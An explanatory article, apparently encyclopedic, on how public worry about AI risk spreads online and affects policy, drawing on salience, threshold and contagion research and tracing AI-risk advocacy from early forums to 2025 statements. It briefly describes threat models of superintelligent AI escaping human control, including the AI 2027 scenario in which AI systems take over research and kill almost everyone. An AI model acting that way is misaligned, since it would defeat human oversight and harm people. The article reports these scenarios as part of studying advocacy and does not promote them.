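# Public concern about AI risk: how it spreads online and whether it changes policy

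## How private worry can become public policy

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to human extinction. Much of the worry centres on superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks. In the early 2000s, the few people who took this risk seriously mostly wrote for one another on mailing lists and internet forums. The worry has since reached the general public. Some advocacy groups now ask governments to place safety duties on AI companies, and others ask for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt.

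A worry can spread widely without changing the law. Sociologists and political scientists studied how worries spread and how laws are made long before anyone campaigned about AI, and most of the useful concepts come from their work on riots, peace marches and pension campaigns.

### The steps from worry to rule

Private worry normally becomes public policy in six steps. A person hears a warning, believes it, ranks the danger above other issues, and acts, perhaps by writing to a legislator or changing a vote. Officials notice, and a rule changes. People do not always take the steps in that order. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, describes interviews with 34 women activists, only 8 of whom had joined on their own initiative. Many of the activists said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had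 met other participants.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones have succeeded. The gap between belief and action is the easiest to measure, and it is large. When the Dutch government was deciding whether to accept American cruise missiles in the 1980s, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema found that 74 percent of survey respondents opposed the missiles and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against them. *The social psychology of protest* (Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) divides the path from belief to action into four stages. A person must sympathise with the cause, know about the event, want to go and be able to go, and some people drop out at each stage.

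Residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a more immediate reason to act after an accident there in March 1979 led more than 150,000 people to leave their homes for a time. Some of them formed a group to stop the plant from restarting. According to *Micromobilization*, only 13 percent of the residents who agreed with the group's goals took part in its activities. Of the rest, 26 percent had never heard of the group, 18 percent cited family or personal preoccupations, and 8 percent said that nobody had invited them. Only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because people may give flattering reasons for not taking part, but disbelief seems to have been a minor obstacle.

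Economists would add that not taking part can be rational. A safer power plant protects everyone nearby, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each resident has a reason to leave the work to others. This free-rider problem should be at least as severe for AI risk, because a good rule would benefit nearly everyone and one person's effort would make little noticeable difference.

Campaigns that get people to act can still fail later. The skills and slogans that attract supporters may do little to help pass a law, or may even make it harder. In 1934 the Townsend Plan, an American movement for old-age pensions, rapidly signed up nearly a million people, but its representatives failed to make a clear case when they testified before Congress (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010, *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*). Its promise of $200 a month had drawn in elderly supporters,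 and opponents then used the same figure to turn the public against the more modest bill that the movement was backing.

### Concern and salience

Concern is what people say worries them when asked, while salience is how much an issue influences their thoughts, votes and actions without prompting. A person can honestly tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI without having to do anything about it, and she may not think about the subject again for a month.

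To better measure salience, pollsters ask questions that don't name any issue. Gallup (2026) asks Americans "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. Large majorities express worry when a question mentions AI, but Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series does not list it separately. In both August and September 2026, 1 percent of respondents named a problem in the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology. The economy and the government dominated the list.

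A simple model of voting shows how a majority can hold a view without putting pressure on politicians. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) sets out the standard version, in which a voter judges a politician by the distance between their positions on each issue. She multiplies each distance by the weight she gives that issue, then adds up the results. Her weights sum to one. Suppose she gives prices a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.02. Being ten points away from her on AI counts 0.2 against a candidate, while being one point away on prices counts 0.5. Even if she holds a firm view on AI and tens of millions of others share it, a legislator can safely ignore them. A company whose profits depend on an AI rule will give that rule far more weight. This is consistent with American data from 1935 to 1979, in which Page and Shapiro (1983) found that policy moved with opinion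 most when the change in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient.

The Gallup question is an imperfect gauge, and Wlezien's paper is mainly a warning about it. An issue can be important to people without being a problem, as national defence often is in peacetime. Wlezien defines how much of an "important problem" an issue is as its importance multiplied by the gap between reality and what a person wants. The "most important problem" is the issue that scores highest. An issue can therefore climb the list because a war ended or inflation fell, even if people care about it no more than before. It can also be the second most important problem for half the country and hardly register in the results. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "unemployment". Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, examined a version that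 asks about the most important "issue" instead, got strikingly similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing. The 1 percent is good evidence that AI was not foremost in most Americans' minds in the late summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence of how people would behave if prices stopped rising.

### Thresholds

Whether a person acts also depends on how many others already have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while a cautious person may wait for 80% or 90% of the others.

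His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join just one rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

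Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. A gap in the distribution of thresholds just above the current share of participants stops the process, even if the people above the gap would willingly join a larger crowd.

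Evenly spaced thresholds may look contrived, so Granovetter also tried a more natural crowd, with thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, the riot stalls at about 6 people. Once it passes roughly 12.2, the final number jumps to nearly 100. He also considered a city in which thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 percent and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37 percent of those crowds, nobody is willing to start, and in another 14 percent, one person is willing to start but nobody is willing to join next. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the city's mix of thresholds could produce a full riot.

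A technology can provoke mass protest in one country and none in its neighbour even when people in both hold almost the same views about it. A failed campaign is therefore weak evidence of indifference, and a sudden wave of resignations or marches is weak evidence that many people have just changed their minds.

Granovetter acknowledged that his basic model takes thresholds as given and assumes that everyone sees and responds to everyone else equally. But people pay more attention to their friends. In his example, a man who will join a riot only if half the crowd does sees 48 rioters out of 100 and holds back. If he counts friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends are rioting, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Social ties can also stop a riot. Adding them to simulations of a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often left a single rioter. Since nobody can measure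 a crowd's thresholds beforehand, the theory is better at explaining why forecasts of protest fail than at producing good ones.

### Simple and complex contagion

The friends in that example matter because some things spread between people more easily than others. *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* (Guilbeault and Centola, 2024) defines a simple contagion as one that can spread through contact with a single person. News of a scandal usually spreads this way.

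In a complex contagion, a person adopts a behavior only after several contacts reinforce it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives high-risk social movements as an example.

The difference between spreading news and spreading a willingness to act matters in the early stages of turning worry into policy. An acquaintance in a distant city is an excellent source of news because he knows things that a person's close friends do not. But he provides little reinforcement, because he is usually the person's only contact in that part of the network. A warning about AI can therefore reach millions of people through acquaintances while the willingness to act on it stays within the groups where it began. Experiments can test how well this holds online.

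### What counts as a result

People who say a campaign worked can mean at least five things. Officials may give the issue attention in speeches and hearings. A legislator may introduce a bill. A company or government may make a voluntary promise, which it can later drop without penalty. A legislature or regulator may adopt a binding rule. Finally, the rule may be enforced and last, which requires money and staff, and the rule must survive the next change of government. In a federal country, a state rule must also avoid preemption, in which a national law or order overrides it.

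A voluntary promise may prepare the way for a law, or it may relieve the pressure that would have produced one. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and carrying it out, and they report that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. They also note that governments sometimes grant a one-off symbolic benefit mainly to reassure voters. A hearing on superintelligence is thus a real result, but one that requires little of a government. Even an enforced rule may fail to reduce the harm it addresses. Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* points out that what a government does is almost always different from what then happens in the world.

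### Telling influence from coincidence

A campaign deserves credit for a rule it demanded only if the rule would otherwise have come later, been weaker or not come at all. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and inferring it from who campaigned can be badly misleading. Amenta and colleagues relate that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from the US Labor Department's affirmative action regulations although the organisations representing them had made little effort to obtain the benefit, while white ethnic groups campaigned for inclusion and were left out.

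Four kinds of evidence help, and the same four apply to every policy campaign, whether its target is modified crops, internet law or AI.

- **Timing.** The pressure has to come before the decision, and the date of the decision may be months earlier than the date of the announcement. If officials had drafted the rule before the first petition, the petition did not cause it.
- **A comparison case.** A similar place without a campaign, or the same place before one, gives some idea of what would have happened anyway. The comparison is rarely clean, because activists tend to organise where conditions suit them.
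- **Officials' own account of their reasons.** Private papers and testimony are worth more than speeches. A minister may thank the public for a decision that a lobbyist secured, and another may deny having given way to protesters when he did.
- **Rival explanations.** Accidents, elections, industry interests and expert advice can each produce a rule without any help from citizens. Accidents are especially confusing, since a single disaster can frighten the public and move officials directly in the same week. Industry is easy to overlook when companies want the rule themselves, for instance because one national standard would suit them better than fifty state laws.

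Studies disagree about how often movements and public opinion influence policy. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles covering 54 movements or movement organisations, and all but 4 of the 54 showed at least one positive effect on politics. They rated the influence as strong or moderate in about 70 percent of the 54. But scholars prefer to study famous movements, which were more often influential in this sample. Influence was weak or absent in 3 of the 24 analyses of American labour, Black civil rights and feminism, compared with 13 of the other 30 where it was weak, absent or negative. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a review of articles from 68 journals, found that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy affected policy. For a young and fairly small movement like the one around AI risk, this bleaker finding is probably the better starting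 point.

Proof that an election helped produce a law does not rule out that a campaign did too, because both can be necessary. In 47 of the 50 cases where Amenta and colleagues found a positive effect, the effect depended on other circumstances, such as a favourable political alignment.

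## Experiments on what spreads online

People usually try to explain why a message spread after it has spread, when almost any of its features can look decisive. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same process several times from the same starting point, or by collecting so many messages that the data also include ones that didn't spread. Most of the good studies concern songs, health websites and news, and only a few very recent ones concern AI.

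### Chance and other people's choices

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of visitors, so differences in a song's popularity between worlds came from chance and from the way early choices swayed later ones.

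The downloads of visitors who saw no counts served as a measure of quality, since they showed what this audience liked when nobody influenced it. Quality was only loosely related to success. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In all eight worlds, the hits took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no counts. To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the gap in each song's market share between pairs of worlds. A song with 8 percent of downloads in one world and 2 percent in another would have a gap of 6 points. The gaps between worlds were larger than those between random halves of the visitors who saw no counts.

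In the first version of the experiment, the site showed the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, it listed them by popularity, much as many social media feeds do, and the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict.

Salganik and colleagues point out that success within any one world looks predictable in hindsight, because its visitors seem to agree so strongly. Someone studying real warnings about AI can observe only one world. The warning that everyone remembers may have been the best of its year, or one of twenty equally good ones that happened to get early attention. The researchers suspect that social influence is stronger in real markets, where there are advertisements and critics and people can talk to each other. But people can judge a warning partly by whether it is true and who wrote it, so chance may matter less for warnings than for songs.

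### Friends who know one another

If people need reinforcement from several contacts before they act, a behavior should spread better where a person's friends also know one another. Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* with 1,528 people from health websites. He gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and emailed them whenever a buddy joined a new health forum. He placed people in either clustered networks, where a person's buddies were also linked to one another, or random networks, where he kept the number of buddies the same but rewired the ties to remove most of this overlap. He ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks each, with 98 to 144 people per network. In each network, the first messages came from a single starting point.

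An average of 53.77 percent of people joined the forum in the clustered networks, compared with 38.26 percent in the random ones, and the forum spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. If it had spread like news, it should have done better in the random networks, because their ties reached new parts of the network sooner. A second message made a person significantly more likely to join, and a third added a smaller boost. Some people joined after one message, so reinforcement helped but wasn't strictly necessary.

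The difference in commitment matters at least as much for a political campaign. Fewer than 15 percent of those who joined after one message returned to the forum, compared with more than 30 percent after two messages and 40 percent after three. Centola did not assign the number of messages at random, so people who joined after one message may have differed from those who waited. But one would expect the quick joiners to be keener, which makes their low return rate more striking.

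Registering for a forum is easy, and Centola expects demanding behaviors to depend even more on reinforcement. These probably include going to a protest or calling a legislator. The experiment also left out accounts with many followers, which are a large part of online life, because no participant had more than eight contacts.

### The 25 percent result

Activists sometimes hope that a movement needs to win over only a quarter of the population before the rest follow. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Players earned money if they both typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers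 then added confederates who always used a different name, to see whether the others would switch.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other players used the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name spread only in the group with the extra one.

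This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but much weaker evidence about where they are in politics. Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect 25 percent to be universal. In their model, players choose whichever name would have paid best in their recent encounters, so the tipping point is lower when they remember fewer encounters. It is somewhat higher when players are biased towards the old name. Earlier theories and field studies of social conventions had suggested figures from 10 to 40 percent.

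The game also differs from a political dispute in ways that favour the minority. The players had no reason to care which name won, so nobody was committed to the old one, and everyone gained by agreeing. In a dispute over AI rules, companies may be just as committed as campaigners, and a voter loses nothing by disagreeing with a stranger. The confederates also pushed their name in every round, so a quarter of adults telling a pollster that AI worries them would not be a committed minority in the same sense.

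### Broadcasts and chains

"Going viral" suggests that a message passes from friend to friend like a disease. A message can also become popular because one account with a huge audience posts it. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, found a way to tell these apart. They reconstructed each cascade, the chain of shares by which a message passes from person to person, as a tree. They then calculated the average distance between all pairs of people in it:

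ν(T) = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of people in tree T, and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between persons i and j. If 100 people repost a celebrity directly, most pairs are two steps apart and ν is 1.98. If the same message passes down a single line of 101 people, ν is 34. A real cascade that spreads through many small branches falls between the two.

The researchers applied the measure to 622 million news stories, videos, pictures and petitions, which Twitter users linked to about 1.2 billion times between July 2011 and June 2012. Popular items spread in very different ways, from pure broadcasts to long branching chains. But structural virality was usually low and did not rise much with popularity. An item's popularity depended mainly on the size of its largest single broadcast.

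Few items spread widely. An earlier paper on seven online services, Goldstein, Watts and Goel's *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), found that over 99 percent of cascades were tiny and ended within one generation of sharing. In their later study of Twitter, Goel and colleagues found that about one item in a thousand became even moderately popular, and roughly one in a million became a viral hit. They also simulated messages spreading like a disease, with every message equally infectious but some people having far more contacts than others. The simulation reproduced many features of the real data, though not the full variety of cascade shapes. So a few cascades can become enormous even when no message is more infectious than the rest.

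The data are more than a decade old and predate Twitter's use of an algorithm to rank its main feed. A recommendation algorithm can now show a post to people who follow neither its author nor anyone who shared it. That probably makes chains of friends even less important, although these data are too old to test this.

Campaigns can spread news well through broadcasts, but Centola's results suggest that broadcasts are much less effective than friends at getting people to act.

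### What the message says

The wording of a message has some influence on whether it spreads, and emotion is the best-studied part of wording. In *What makes online content viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) analysed which of nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles, published over three months, made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. They controlled for where each article appeared on the website and for how long. Positive articles did better overall than negative ones, but articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety also did well. *Emotion and Virality* (2014), an article on the same research, reports that sadness tends to make people share less. The researchers also ran experiments that varied the emotion a piece evoked, which makes it more likely that emotion was a cause of the sharing.

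A warning that makes readers anxious or angry may therefore spread further than one that leaves them resigned. This is a tendency across thousands of articles, based on what readers of one newspaper chose to e-mail to people they knew.

Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "evil", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, mostly among people on the same political side.

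Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, tried to reproduce the effect in other sets of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also built a deliberately absurd model that predicted retweets from the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, and the moral-emotional model performed no better. Moral language might still help in some debates, but the 20 percent figure is not a safe basis for planning a campaign.

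*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 cascades of stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false. People were 70 percent more likely to retweet the false stories, which also spread faster and through longer chains. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size and found that the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. False stories formed longer chains because their cascades were bigger. The most likely explanation is that people were somewhat more willing to pass them on at each step, rather than that falsehoods travel in a special way, as many readers of the 2018 paper concluded.

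A small increase in people's willingness to share a message can greatly enlarge its audience. Suppose each person who receives a message passes it to R others on average, with R below 1. The expected total audience from one starting person is then 1/(1 − R), which is 10 people at R = 0.90 and 20 at R = 0.95. An increase of about 6 percent in willingness to share has doubled the audience. Good wording can therefore increase total reach across hundreds of messages, even though luck and large accounts determine how far most single messages spread.

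### Who talks about AI, and when

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about AI by seventeen groups of users from January 2025 to August 2026. Bluesky is a social network similar to Twitter, and the researchers found the groups through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. Mentions of most AI products jumped at a launch or a scandal and then fell back to their previous level. But mentions of Anthropic's Claude rose in early 2026, before either of the Claude events in the study, and stayed high.

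The researchers looked most closely at DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released on January 20, 2025. Groups close to AI began discussing it within days, but most others hardly mentioned it until January 27, when DeepSeek's app was top of Apple's American app store and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value. That day's front-page news drew in outsiders whom a week of specialist discussion had not. Even then, how much a group participated depended heavily on how close it already was to the subject.

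| Group on Bluesky | Accounts | Share that posted about DeepSeek | Posts per participant | Peak R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 1,322 | 21.1% | 5.75 | 1.43 |
| Pro-AI activists | 349 | 19.8% | 5.06 | 1.81 |
| Anti-AI activists | 588 | 16.0% | 3.57 | 1.08 |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | 4.24 | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | 4.20 | 1.46 |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% | 2.46 | 1.03 |
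| Political science | 3,060 | 4.0% | 2.64 | 1.28 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2,460 | 2.0% | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Marine biology | 1,049 | 0.4% | 1.25 | no estimate |

R₀ comes from a model based on those used in epidemiology. A person who has not yet posted starts posting at a rate of βe + μ, where e is the number of active accounts she follows, β is the influence of each, and μ is her direct reaction to the news. People stop posting at a rate γ. The model gives R₀ = βλ/γ, where λ measures how strongly the group's network can amplify a signal. When R₀ is above 1, conversation can sustain itself for a while, and when it is below 1, conversation needs a continuing supply of outside news.

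Pro-AI and anti-AI activists reacted to the news almost equally, at about 110 times their usual rate. The conversation then grew larger and lasted longer among the pro-AI activists because, according to the model, it spread more strongly within their network. The comparison covers only about 70 pro-AI and 94 anti-AI participants, and the estimates have no margins of error, so it is weak evidence that AI's critics are generally worse at keeping a conversation going.

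The bursts were short. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data, activity peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of January 27. An account counted as active for 24 hours after each post, so the busiest 24 hours in those groups began on January 27. When Huynh and colleagues tried the method on a political rally in June 2025, almost all of the engineers' posts about the rally fell within a single day.

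Much of the later activity came from people who had already posted. The model treats anyone who starts posting again as a new participant, and in the general AI group it overestimated the number of participants by a factor of 2.39. One account posted about DeepSeek 137 times, so the number of posts greatly overstates how many people were involved. The researchers did not check whether the same accounts reacted to each later launch, so the study does not show whether more people became involved over the months. Starter packs also favour prominent accounts. A post that mentions DeepSeek may express delight, worry or interest in Nvidia shares.

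The largest collection of posts that express worry about AI comes from the discussion site Reddit. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and identified 575,000 about harm from AI. The monthly number of these posts rose throughout the period. More than 70 percent of them described harm to the person posting. Frustration with AI products was by far the largest category, at 45 percent.

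Few of the posts expressed fear of catastrophe. The researchers placed 40,959 posts, about 7 percent, under anxiety and existential distress, and that category includes people afraid of losing their careers. Concentration of power came up too rarely to get its own category. The method undercounts worry about superintelligence because it excluded discussions of hypothetical harms, such as arguments that AI might end humanity, unless the author clearly expressed distress.

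Specific events also produced spikes on Reddit. Posts grieving for a lost AI companion surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. These users had experienced the change themselves and didn't need campaigners to tell them about it.

The rise in monthly posts is weaker evidence of spreading concern than it looks. Rowe and colleagues counted posts rather than authors, so the same people could simply have been posting more often. They also chose the 1,000 communities by how much their members discussed AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This favored communities that took up the subject late over those that had lost interest, which could exaggerate the rise. The researchers checked 50 of the posts that the language model had selected and found that 35 were about AI harm.

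Even people who seek out a forum on the dangers of AI are often worried about more personal problems. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, with about 26,500 members between them. Existential risk and loss of control over AI accounted for 12.32 percent of the posts they sorted by theme, slightly less than chatbot addiction and dependency. This is partly because one of the two communities exists to discuss addiction.

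### Forecasting a single message

If an AI researcher with 2,000 followers posts a warning, the safest forecast is that some of her followers will see it and almost nobody else will. Learning that a famous account or a national newspaper will repeat it should change that forecast far more than any improvement to the wording. If the post spreads widely, most of the discussion will probably end within a few days, and people who already talk about AI will probably write much of it.

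Nobody could reliably predict which of ten well-written warnings would spread most, so a campaign with ten good ideas would probably do better to try them all than to spend a month perfecting one. The most shared warning would also be a poor guide to what the public finds convincing, because people share things they doubt or want to mock, and many who are persuaded share nothing. To find out whether a warning changes minds, researchers have to randomly assign who reads it and then ask participants what they believe.

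## How AI risk left a small forum, 2000 to 2025

The warning that advanced AI might kill everyone took more than twenty years to reach a mass audience, and its central argument hardly changed in that time. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the two best-known warnings of 2025 back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. The argument is that an AI system that could improve its own design would get better at improving it, and this "intelligence explosion" would produce superintelligence. If the system's goals conflicted with human survival, people could not stop it.

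### From mailing lists to a bestseller

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and a small circle argued about superintelligence on mailing lists, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking that became the main place for these arguments. Its members expected newcomers to read hundreds of earlier essays and used their own vocabulary, which helped them argue precisely but made much of their writing hard for outsiders to follow. Publicity was not their main aim. MIRI (2025) says it focused on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and has since turned to "raising an alarm".

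LessWrong supplied writers and first drafts more than it supplied a mass readership. Yudkowsky co-wrote the most prominent AI book of 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, posted on the forum the forerunner of 2025's most prominent AI scenario. The web-traffic company Similarweb (2025) estimates that even in October 2025, LessWrong had only 1.8 million visits, including repeat visits. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research, had 279,500.

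Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took the argument to readers of serious non-fiction in 2014. He was an Oxford professor published by a university press, and Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom may have benefited from concern that was already growing, as well as adding to it. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found increasing concern about losing control of AI, as cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026).

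The book kept much of the forum's reasoning, but its stories were easier to repeat. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but doubted that it was necessarily the greatest risk.

### ChatGPT, a letter and a sentence

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone could now type a question and get a fluent answer, which probably did more than any book to prepare people for a campaign about extinction, though the release did not include one.

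On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later, Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Elon Musk funded and advised the institute. Within a year, more than 30,000 people had signed.

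The letter appealed to more people than the forum's argument had, partly because it covered disinformation and lost jobs as well as losing control of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described the letter's more catastrophic risks as "out of the realms of science fiction". By the first anniversary, the institute's own summary, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), listed misinformation, mass unemployment, terrorism and concentrated power among the dangers, but mentioned uncontrollable systems, the forum's original concern, only in passing.

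No lab paused in response to the letter. Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and The Decoder later concluded that the letter had not affected the industry's pace.

Governments did become more active on AI. Aguirre pointed to US Senate hearings, an executive order from President Biden on sharing safety test results, a British summit where 28 countries signed a declaration, and the European Union's AI Act. The letter cannot have prompted the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The others came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT, which had been released less than four months before it. No country got ChatGPT without the letter, so there is no comparison case. The letter may have brought some hearings forward, but ChatGPT alone would probably have led to many of them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

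In June 2026, three years after the letter requesting a pause, the AI company Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own model was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Those reasons came from inside the lab, so if the 2023 letter contributed, it did so by making the word "pause" familiar.

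On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit, published a 22-word statement that lowering the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DailyAI (2023) counted 350 signatories at launch. They included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leaders from Meta had signed, and the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

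The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. The list of signatories could encourage experts who were waiting for others to speak first, such as a professor who would speak up only if a hundred colleagues did.

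The coalition could form because the statement was so short, but the statement gave it little to do. The sentence doesn't explain how AI might kill anyone or ask any government for anything, so an executive could sign it and keep training models. It still changed what people could say without embarrassment. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, said ChatGPT had made very capable AI a respectable topic and the statement had done the same for extinction.

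### A scenario, a book and a petition

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a story that assigns dates to events at a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone. One co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the team's material, and the others credited him with the fun parts. Within weeks almost a million people had visited the website, according to Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 had watched an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

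80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, reached far more people with a YouTube video about the scenario. It expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December 2025. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, reported that it had passed 10 million by March. The average view lasted about ten minutes, or 29 percent of the video.

*AI 2027* lost much of its uncertainty as it spread. The scenario followed the single path its writers considered most likely, but their median forecast was later than the dates in the story, partly because a market crash or a war could delay AI development. Douthat's *New York Times* conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project was still correcting common misunderstandings about its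 dates.

Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the scenario's audience broadly took it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. An official who reads it that way has a reason to speed up AI development.

That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which dropped the hedging, even in its title. The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. That rank reflects sales relative to other books that week and is weak evidence of how many people read it. Coverage was unusually broad, ranging from the BBC to right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon's show, *War Room*.

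The book's blunt tone was deliberate. Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes a split between "incrementalists", who think moderate language keeps academics and officials listening, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and would respond to a blunt one. The book's success doesn't show which approach works better, since nobody released a moderate version to compare it with. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explained. MIRI says that several members of Congress called the book valuable to their thinking, but that it remains to be seen how much action will follow. This claim comes from a fundraising appeal, so it is fairly weak evidence of influence, although the caveat makes it more credible.

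In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another, much shorter text, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

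Almost 65,000 people had signed by the Future of Life Institute's next newsletter, and a 2026 list from the institute has 134,015 signatures. Nearly half therefore came soon after the launch, much as conversation about AI news on Bluesky came in bursts. At least 5,000 signatures came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The signatories may have understood the text differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, then told reporters that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Anyone who signed it taking "prohibition" literally agreed to something stronger. The text also leaves open who would decide when there was public support.

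### The ideas that became jokes

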